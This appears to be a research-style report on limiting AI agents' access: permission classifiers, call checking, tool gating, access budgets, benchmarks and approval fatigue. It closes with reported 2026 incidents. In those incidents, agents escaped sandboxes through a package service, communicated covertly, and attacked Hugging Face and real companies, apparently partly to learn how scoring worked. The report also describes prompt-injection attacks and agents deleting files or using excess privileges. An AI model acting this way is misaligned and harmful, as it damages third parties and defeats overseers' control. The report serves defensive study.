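The risk score counts a high-risk permission as 3, a medium-risk one as 2 and a low-risk one as 1. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over permission types. RoBERTa-large granted less unnecessary access than Haiku but wrongly denied permissions in about twice as many tasks. The test had only 100 tasks, so RoBERTa-large's true rate of wrongful denial could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

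Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for deployment should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. The strictest setting for RoBERTa-large raised precision to 0.941 and wrongful denials to 27% of tasks. A hypothetical version that used a fixed list to decide when the agent could send external email came closer, with a precision of 0.940 but wrongful denials in 18% of tasks.

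In Noyan's headline result, the full system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted access that an agent would have if it held all 15 permissions for every task. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9%. The ceilings are a more realistic baseline, because few companies would give every agent every permission. The classifier removed 78.3% of the access that the ceilings left. This measure counts wrongful denials as removed access, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The full system denied a necessary permission in 23% of tasks.

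The rules against dangerous pairs made no difference to this result, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. The rules reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair, and the rules had removed one permission only because the department's role contained the other.

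Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after using the first, but hasn't tested this. The approach would avoid nearly all of the wrongful blocks but leave both credentials within the agent's reach.

The evaluation has other limits, most of which Noyan acknowledges. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation doesn't show how the classifier handles a description that an attacker has altered to get more access. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have memorised what each department usually needs. Some permissions were also too broad for any classifier to get right. "Read database", for example, covered both harmless and sensitive data, and accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants.

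The results are good evidence that software can narrow a role's permissions for ordinary, clearly described tasks. They are much weaker evidence about the cloud-cost agent, because the system has to predict every permission before the task begins.

### Checking the exact call

A permission to transfer money can still be too broad when the user has asked for one particular transfer. PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, compares each call with the one the task implies. In their example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

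1. The user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program. Fixed software extracts the part that determines which call the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi account of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature and a record of how it produced that figure.
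4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and passes on Citi's signed reply. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and accepts the payment.

If a planted instruction makes the agent request a payment of $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user for approval. A general limit of $500 per payment would allow the $301 payment. Sharma and colleagues therefore see PAuth as a supplement to general limits.

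PAuth was tested on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from what the user had asked for, such as payments with a changed amount. It accepted every legitimate task and referred every altered call to the user. Over a quarter of the tasks needed at least five calls, so a user who had to approve every call would have been interrupted often.

The perfect score depends on demanding assumptions. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user has read it carefully, and that each service's model translates it correctly. The services also have to see the task's text. When an argument depends on a model's judgement or on the contents of a file, PAuth can't calculate the expected value, so it asks the user. For example, it asks if the task is to email "the third email address" in a contacts file, unless the agent looks up the address first and the user confirms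 the revised task.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Software can also control which tools the model can call at each step. AgenTRIM lists an agent's tools before deployment and then filters them at each step, a filter that Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The filter often let through the attack that involved visiting a website, which used a tool that AgenTRIM had labelled low-risk.

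MiniScope, another system that Parkinson and colleagues describe, derives a hierarchy of permissions and enforces access for each task. In such a hierarchy, permission to read one calendar might rank below permission to read all of them. Software can then look for the narrowest permission that covers the calls a task requires.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose risk-aware causal gating. For each tool, somebody records what must be true before the agent can use it, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is and what approval it requires. Software then looks for the cheapest chain of tools that leads to the goal:

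cost of a chain = number of tools + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The company chooses λ, and at the default of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the cost as eight extra low-risk steps. The agent sees only the next tool in the chain, and a risky tool stays hidden until a trusted source has recorded the required approval. For example, an agent replying to Dana's email can't see the email-sending tool until the recipient has been confirmed.

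Iyer and Babu tested the method with 100 simulated tools. Their agent was a simple program that followed a planted instruction whenever the tool named in the instruction was visible to it.

| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that step | 1.51 | 75% |
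| Next tool in the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed all the legitimate tasks under each of these methods. Iyer and Babu later tested causal gating with seven commercial and open models and found the same drop, from 25% to zero. But the test forced the models to choose a tool wherever the provider's software allowed it, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models would have refused the planted instruction.

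Causal gating depends on the approval records. Iyer and Babu found that the protection fails if planted text can create a false approval. In their benchmark, reading a file can count as approval to delete it, which is a weaker check than most companies would want. Causal gating also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool after a legitimate approval, or from leaking data through a tool labelled low-risk.

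### Deriving a sub-agent's permissions from written procedures

A main agent that delegates work has to decide what each sub-agent may use. Records of successful work are a poor guide, because a sub-agent may have opened five files when it needed only one. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) looks for better evidence in skills, which are packages of instructions and files that show an agent how to do a certain kind of work. If a skill has a step for checking survey measurements, that step indicates which files and tools a sub-agent would need.

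The researchers used a language model to turn skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher model followed each procedure, delegated steps to sub-agents and specified what each could access. The same model, in a separate role, judged the results and kept 2,871 of 4,413 attempts. The researchers then removed the procedures from the kept attempts and trained smaller models on them, so the smaller models had to infer the right permissions from the task alone.

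The table shows results for the larger of the two trained models. Precision here measures how well the main agent avoids granting access that its sub-agents don't need.

| | Before training | Trained with procedures | Trained without procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for tools | 59.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Precision for files | 35.4% | 59.5% | 38.3% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% | 53.5% |

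The last column shows the results when the teacher had the skill but no step-by-step procedure. Precision for files rose by only 2.9 points instead of 24.1, because the teacher had to infer what each step needed. A company that has never written down how to investigate a rise in cloud spending has neither the skill nor the procedure.

Training can still carry over to tasks without a procedure. In one test task, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images supported a reported boundary change. Before training, it gave a legal sub-agent a whole folder of documents and three tools. After training, it gave the sub-agent one document and one tool, and completed the task. But the trained model's overall precision for files was below 60%, so software outside the model still needs to enforce access limits.

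### Making the agent pay for access

The methods so far mostly try to determine the right permissions from the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting the agent's needs change as it works, while making additional access progressively more expensive. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request temporary permissions within an outer limit. Each permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it:

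cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all temporary permissions

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the budget.

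In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a program in a public repository. It already reads text from outsiders, so permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to read and write would use 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds a second property and s doubles to 3 (3 × (1 + 3) = 12). The agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access and works for another six. Its repeated request raises the rate to 14 units a minute, so the task uses 93 units in total (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14). Requesting both permissions at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

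The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can give up a permission early. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all temporary permissions, whether or not the agent cooperates.

In a simulated attack, a planted instruction made the agent collect private code, and it gained access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for another. The budget limited what the agent could read, but the rule against forbidden combinations stopped it from publishing the code. As the paper acknowledges, an agent can leak data within seconds, so a budget isn't enough to prevent harm that the company can't undo.

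Elastic least privilege is still a proposal. The researchers illustrate it with a short simulation, using numbers they picked for the purpose, and leave building the system to future work. The system would also need to control every way the agent can act, because the agent could otherwise get around it with something like a forgotten key in a configuration file.

Three of the researchers have since tested one part of the proposal with a colleague. Parkinson and colleagues gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three unnecessarily powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but each ordinary tool failed the first time with a temporary error. In some runs, the researchers gave each model a power rating from 1 to 10 for every tool, but they never penalized it for using one. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B. Among the models that often chose powerful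 tools, it had the highest rate of safe completion when given both kinds of help.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Power ratings | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least power necessary | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
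| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The ratings alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. After all three ordinary tools failed, the model chose a powerful one instead of retrying an ordinary one. The instruction helped more, probably because it also advised the model to retry. Showing an agent these ratings therefore seems like a useful addition to enforced limits. Whether a real access budget would change its choices further is untested.

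In the same test, two of the smaller models used a powerful tool in only 6–8% of tasks when no tool failed, but in 70–88% when the ordinary tools failed at first. A refusal isn't the same as a temporary error, but an agent wrongly denied permission may also look for a more powerful way to finish the task.

### What companies can already use

Ordinary products support some parts of task-scoped access. AWS lets a company set a permissions boundary, which can enforce part of the outer limit by capping what an identity can do. GitHub can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. Products for managing administrators' accounts can grant extra access for a limited time, with or without human approval.

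Noyan points out that such products don't work out permissions from the content of the task. For recurring tasks, a company can work them out by hand. It might define one set of permissions for checking backups and another for reviewing idle machines, then issue the relevant set for an hour. This gives it much of the benefit without a new classifier, but only for kinds of task it has anticipated.

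### When the task is vague

The cloud-cost agent was originally told to find out why spending rose. None of the tests above used a task quite like this, but we can work out where each method would have difficulty.

| Method | What it relies on | Likely difficulty with "find out why spending rose" |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier | A description that indicates which permissions the task needs | The text suggests billing data but not storage settings or contracts |
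| PAuth | Calls that follow from the text | Most calls depend on the agent's judgement, so it keeps asking the user |
| Causal gating | A defined goal and known effects for each tool | Almost any tool that reads data might reveal the cause |
| Skill-derived permissions | Written procedures to learn from | Nobody has written one for a new kind of problem |
| Elastic least privilege | An outer limit, a budget and accurate labels | The agent can start, but nothing in the budget shows whether a request is relevant |

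The company would do better to start with billing data and monitoring logs and add permissions as the agent finds clues, because granting everything the investigation might need would be close to giving the agent all the access its outer limit allows. Adding permissions this way turns the broad instruction into a series of specific tasks. "Check whether the storage system made every backup twice in March" is clear enough for a classifier to suggest the permission (read, storage settings), which can expire once the agent has the answer.

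Wrongful denials would add up over such a series. If each of five stages had the 23% rate that Noyan measured for whole tasks, and the errors were independent, about 27% of investigations would finish without a wrongful denial (0.77^5). The rate for a single stage might well be lower, because a specific question usually needs fewer permissions.

Repeated expansion can also bring back the broad access the company wanted to avoid. An agent that starts with two permissions and adds one at each of five stages ends up with seven if it keeps them all, but never holds more than three if each added permission expires before the next begins. Even then, it may retain what it read at every stage, so the company should check forbidden combinations against everything the agent has accessed during the session. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* takes this approach, but it blocks some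 legitimate work until a person approves an exception or a trusted mechanism cleans the data and passes it to a separate session.

A budget slows the expansion but doesn't end it. With the paper's example figures, a full budget of 600 units that refills at five units a minute provides at most 3,000 units over an eight-hour day. That could be enough to hold an average of six read permissions all day, and the agent could choose six different ones the next day. The proposal also suggests that owners consider making a permission permanent if the agent requests it often. Each addition may be reasonable, but after a year of them the agent's baseline could look like a human role that has accumulated too many permissions.

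The more specific tasks are also open to tampering in a way that the original instruction wasn't. A person wrote "find out why spending rose", but the agent would usually write the request to check the backups, after reading logs that may contain planted instructions. If an attacker gets the agent to write "check the customer database for duplicate records", a classifier may correctly identify the permissions for a task that nobody at the company wanted. A person or a separate system has to check that the new task still serves the original one.

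## Who should decide that the agent needs more access?

Suppose the cloud-cost agent has ruled out duplicate backups and now suspects that the cloud provider raised its prices. To check, it needs to read the company's contract with the provider. The contract is in a database that nobody has rated for the outer limit, so the software blocks the request until somebody decides to allow it.

The decision could fall to the agent, the user who gave it the task, the owner of the contract database, or an automatic policy.

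| Decider | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Has the details of the investigation | May take more than it needs, or follow a planted instruction |
| The user | Knows what the task is for | Wants the answer, and may not know what else the database contains |
| The system's owner | Knows the data and who may see it | Knows little about the investigation and may take days to reply |
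| An automatic policy | Answers at once and consistently | Covers only the cases somebody anticipated |

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users may lack security expertise, and suggest inferring a policy from the user's request or having administrators write one. Letting the agent decide would be quicker than any of these options, so it matters how well models judge what access they need.

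### Choosing between narrow and powerful tools

The test of 11 models cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). They built ToolPrivBench, the set of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues later used to test power ratings. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the three ordinary and three powerful tools could complete the task on its own. Ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns to finish.

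Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the 11 models had over-privilege rates above 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made a large difference here too. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked would have missed most of this behaviour. A company would probably want to know before the agent switched to an administrator's tool, even though an engineer might well do the same after two failures and the agent couldn't know that the errors were temporary.

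General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privileges worked better and reduced the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%. Parkinson and colleagues also replaced their power ratings with irrelevant details in the same format. These details didn't reduce over-privileged choices as the ratings had, so the models were responding to what the ratings meant.

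In all these tests, the models already had the powerful tools, so the results show what can happen after a company grants too much access. They are only indirect evidence of how much access an agent would request.

### Listing permissions before the work starts

Yan, Weng and colleagues tested that more directly in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026). Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model reads the instructions, inspects the environment and lists the files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Software checks whether an agent can do the work with the permissions the model listed, and whether an attack succeeds.

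Leading models often left out permissions that the work required and granted others that it didn't use or that exposed sensitive files. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would fix one kind of error and worsen the other. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either, because each then more consistently granted too much or too little.

Splitting the decision into two steps did help. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might access, then checked whether each entry was justified and how sensitive it was. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested. A company could handle access requests the same way, with the agent proposing a list and a separate component trimming it.

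Sometimes there is no single correct list of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. It found that more than one minimal set of permissions was sufficient for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. For example, a task might be possible with permission to read either calendars or mailboxes. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which data the company would rather expose. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't settle the choice, since Microsoft assigns the same level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (separate operations that software can call) and another that reaches 355.

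### Granting access to sub-agents

An agent that creates sub-agents also has to decide what access to give them. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers in 41 simulated work scenarios, with 258 rounds of questions. The manager could read only text and open only part of the workspace, so it had to create sub-agents to do the rest and choose the tools and folders each could use. Every manager had the same models available as sub-agents, so differences in the results came from the managers. *From Procedures to Permissions* used this benchmark for the training results described earlier.

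Precision for files is the number of files a sub-agent opened divided by the number it was allowed to open. Precision for tools is the same ratio for the types of tools it used. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Manager | Tasks completed | Precision for tools | Precision for files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 76.4% | 36.6% |
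| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

Every manager scored below 50% for files, so even the best gave its sub-agents about twice as many files as they opened. The extra access didn't lead to more completed tasks. All the managers except GLM-4.7-Flash scored at least 92% for keeping tools that can change data away from sub-agents that only had to read. Models seem to follow a clear rule about access far more reliably than they judge how much access is enough.

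Sub-agents also tried to open files outside their limits. Excluding GLM-4.7-Flash, the average ranged from 0.48 attempts per sub-agent under GPT-5.5 to 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of those files may have been necessary, in which case the manager had withheld access the sub-agents needed while granting access they didn't, as in AuthBench.

The precision figures are approximate because they measure the access a sub-agent used rather than the access it needed, so a sub-agent that opens irrelevant files makes its manager look more precise.

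When an instruction is vague, the agent also has to work out which uses of its existing permissions the user intended. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked four coding agents to tidy a folder containing two rubbish files, two project files and an old backup of credentials. Three agents deleted the backup. The user hadn't told them to leave it alone, but people rarely list everything that is off-limits.

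### Training a model to use less access

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) tested whether training could teach an agent this restraint. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, working through a command line and MCP tools.

A program called a broker examined each action before it ran and checked its effects afterwards. It scored the action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and making lasting changes. Each task came with an "envelope" of the scores that were sufficient to complete it. For each kind of authority, the excess was:

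excess = max(highest score the agent reached − score in the envelope, 0)

Editing a file would count as excess if the task only required the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, but it might not if the task required an edit. The broker also counted attempts it blocked, because they showed what the agent would have done otherwise.

Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each. Training rewarded it for completing the task and gathering the necessary evidence, and penalised it for excess authority, blocked actions and forbidden reads. They then compared it with the untrained model in 2,896 attempts at 500 other tasks. An attempt counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task, had the evidence, made only the required changes and used no excess authority.

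| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Completed the task but used excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| Completed the task, safely or not | 68.92% | 99.27% |

Of the trained model's 988 additional safe successes, about 879 came from completing more tasks and about 109 from using excess authority less often. The model didn't lower its error rate by refusing to act. Of the 500 test tasks, 200 were of kinds the model hadn't practised, and it completed all 1,020 attempts at these safely, compared with 689 before training. However, these tasks used the same broker and general structure as the practice tasks.

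The headline results come from the best of three training runs. On a subset of 206 test tasks, the three runs achieved safe success rates of 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, compared with 61.7% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu chose the second run based on these results, then tested it on all 500 tasks, including those 206. The other two runs also produced substantial improvements, but a company that repeats the training once shouldn't expect 98%.

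The restraint carried over poorly to ToolPrivBench, where the rate of over-privileged choices was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. When the prompt told the models to use the least privilege necessary, the rates were 41.2% and 37.9%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. This reduced the rate to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. Training seems to work best on the kinds of situation it covers, and an open-ended agent will face situations that its training didn't cover.

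### Why the trained model still needs permission gates

Tu and Tu recommend keeping sandboxes and permission gates, which check an action before it runs. Training makes an agent less likely to request unnecessary access but can't guarantee that it won't. At an error rate of 0.79%, an agent that attempted 1,000 tasks a day would complete about eight with excess authority, and its error rate on unfamiliar tasks might be much higher. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that attackers can manipulate a model's judgement, so explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority.

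The tasks in the study also differ from open-ended work because somebody had defined a sufficient envelope for each one. A company could do that for the invoice agent but not for the cloud-cost agent. Even after an investigation, people might disagree about whether the cloud-cost agent needed to look at the contract to rule out a price increase.

The study covered some skills that the cloud-cost agent needs, such as recovering from errors, ignoring planted instructions and recognising when to ask a person. But the training depended on comparing every attempt with a known standard. Tu and Tu also cite FORTIS, a benchmark on which ten leading models made more over-privileged choices when requests were incomplete or poorly defined, as many of the cloud-cost agent's instructions will be.

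### Approval fatigue

If the agent can't be trusted with the decision, a person can approve each request, but NIST warns that this can lead to consent fatigue, also called approval fatigue. An agent working on a complicated task keeps needing new data or tools, and each request stops its work until the user responds. When nearly all the requests are harmless, the user learns to click "allow" without reading them so that the work can continue.

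NIST compares an agent's repeated approval requests to an attack on login systems in which an intruder with a stolen password sends the victim one confirmation request after another until the victim accepts. An agent can wear its user down the same way without an attacker. The log will then record that a person approved the action, even though nobody really considered it.

According to Tu and Tu, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the rate would be the same if 7% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those. A company needs to know how many bad requests people approve, and could find out by including some harmless test requests that they ought to refuse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a similar study, which would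 also measure how long people take to decide.

Careful approval takes time. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, its user spends 20 minutes a day on them. A person responsible for 20 such agents would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes a day.

Anthropic's response was an automatic mode in which other models approve or block Claude Code's actions. Tu and Tu report that it missed about nine (17%) of a chosen set of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. They also cite outside tests in which it missed as many as 81%, and in which its checks didn't cover 36.8% of actions. This can happen when an agent makes a change by editing a file and the check covers only the equivalent command. The outside tests were designed to stress the system, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. Both show that fixed limits are still needed when a model replaces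 the person.

Grouping requests could help people notice a problem. In the attack simulated in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, once the coding agent's budget is too small for another private repository, the system combines that request and the next 21 into one question for the owner. A request for one repository might look routine, but a request for 22 private repositories to summarise some public comments is clearly suspicious. If the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires.

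NIST mentions another approach, in which a person approves a "flight plan" of the agent's intended actions. This suits the invoice agent, whose steps are much the same each time. The cloud-cost agent would need a new plan whenever its findings changed the direction of the investigation, but this would still interrupt people less often than asking them to approve every action.

### What an access request should show

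A person can't judge a prompt such as "The agent needs additional access to continue". The request should state the action, the system, the data, the duration, whether the company can undo the result, and the reason. For the contract, the request might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read one document, without exporting it | The permission that the software would enforce |
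| System | Contract database | The access inventory |
| Data | Contract with the cloud provider, including confidential discounts | The database's own labels |
| Duration | 20 minutes, for this task only | The proposed credential |
| Reversibility | The company can end the access but can't undo a leak | The access inventory |
| Reason | Maria Lind asked why spending rose | The task record |
| Agent's explanation | Unit prices appear to have risen in March | The agent, unverified |
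| Already accessed | Billing data, monitoring logs, storage settings | The session log |

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation from trusted records, because a planted instruction could control what the agent says. The table includes the agent's statement because it may be useful, but labels it so that the owner doesn't mistake it for fact. The last row helps the owner spot a forbidden combination, such as access to the monitoring logs and the confidential contract together with a way to send data outside the company.

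An approval should cover only what the approver saw. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends tying each approval to a specific task, not treating a vague instruction as consent to a critical action, and requiring separate confirmation before an agent deletes files, changes system settings, transfers data or uses a high-privilege tool. An instruction to "find out why spending rose and propose cuts" would therefore not authorise the agent to make the cuts.

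An approval can also go out of date. Suppose that at ten o'clock Lind approves stopping 12 idle machines, but a developer starts using one of them before the agent acts at eleven. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that the basis for an approval must still be valid when an action takes lasting effect. Immediately before stopping the machines, the software should therefore check again that all 12 are idle.

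A request should never include a prompt for a password or key. MCP's elicitation feature lets a request for more information reach the user during a task. NIST warns that it could be used to obtain credentials, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The MCP specification also warns against using it for sensitive information.

### Allocating decisions by consequence

The allocation below is an untested starting point, synthesized from the evidence and recommendations above. The agent may always propose access, but it never approves its own request.

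| Consequence of the access | Who decides | Cloud-cost example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data of low sensitivity, within the outer limit | Automatic policy | Read storage settings for 20 minutes |
| Makes a change that the company can mostly undo | Automatic policy up to a fixed cap, with the user confirming that the task includes the change | Stop 12 idle test machines |
| Reads sensitive data or enters an unrated system | The system's owner | Read the cloud provider's contract |
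| Could disrupt live services, have a lasting effect or send data outside | The system's owner, for each exact action | Change a configuration file in source control |
| Exceeds the outer limit or completes a forbidden combination | Nobody during the task; changing the limit is a separate decision | Delete backups |

The automatic policy should use fixed rules wherever possible. A model can suggest which rule applies, but it shouldn't be able to override a refusal. Handling low-risk requests automatically leaves people with fewer to review, so they are more likely to read each one.

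The system's owner should decide whether the agent gets more access. As the user, Lind can judge whether the price of cloud services is worth investigating, but the head of purchasing owns the contract database and has to decide whether an agent may read the contract. If Lind owned both the task and the data, a second person should review any action with serious consequences, because Lind would have an interest in getting the answer quickly.

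If the head of purchasing approves the same request every month, the company could rate the database and let the automatic policy handle similar requests. The company should still issue the permission separately for each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* points out that frequent use shows an agent needs a permission, but doesn't show that holding it permanently is safe.

If nobody answers, the request should expire and the agent should continue with the access it has. It can report that prices may have risen and that it couldn't check the contract. An employee with access can then look up the price.

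## What do the incidents of 2026 show about agents reaching unintended systems?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents in tests and training got into systems their operators never meant them to reach. Four of these incidents are documented well enough to ask whether an access inventory would have helped. In one, the agents used a route that nobody had counted as a way onto the internet. In another, they used a route that the operators had considered but wrongly believed was closed. In the other two, the agents were allowed to use the internet but used it for something their operators hadn't intended.

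### The package service that led to Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model. Each agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally so that agents wouldn't have to contact public sites themselves.

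According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. There they found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the server programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

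The agents worked together, although OpenAI had given them no way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents used Artifactory as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

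Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Either way, someone who read the tasks beforehand would probably not have listed Hugging Face's internal servers among the systems the agents might try to enter.

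Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Three days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

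OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

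OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the parts that the agents had exploited and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws, but Artifactory could still connect to outside sites, and the agents found another way to use that connection. By then OpenAI knew that agents could reach the internet through Artifactory, but it wrongly believed that its repairs were sufficient.

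An inventory could have included this route even if nobody knew about the flaws. The agents could send requests to Artifactory, and Artifactory could fetch material from outside, so a cautious analyst would have recorded a connection from the sandbox to Artifactory and another from Artifactory to the internet. The message board was even easier to anticipate. METR found that agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so testing those permissions would have shown that they also gave agents a limited ability to write where other agents could read.

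The cloud-cost agent could have the same problem. Suppose the company cuts the agent's code sandbox off from the internet but lets it keep installing packages through a shared service. The inventory would lose the arrow from the sandbox to the internet, but it would need two new ones:

sandbox → package service → internet

The agent's reachable systems would still include the internet until the company either replaced the service with an offline copy of approved packages or was confident that the service couldn't forward other requests. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

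### The connection that Anthropic thought was closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a simulated network. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

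Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.
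- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the system was real.

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. It identified all three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

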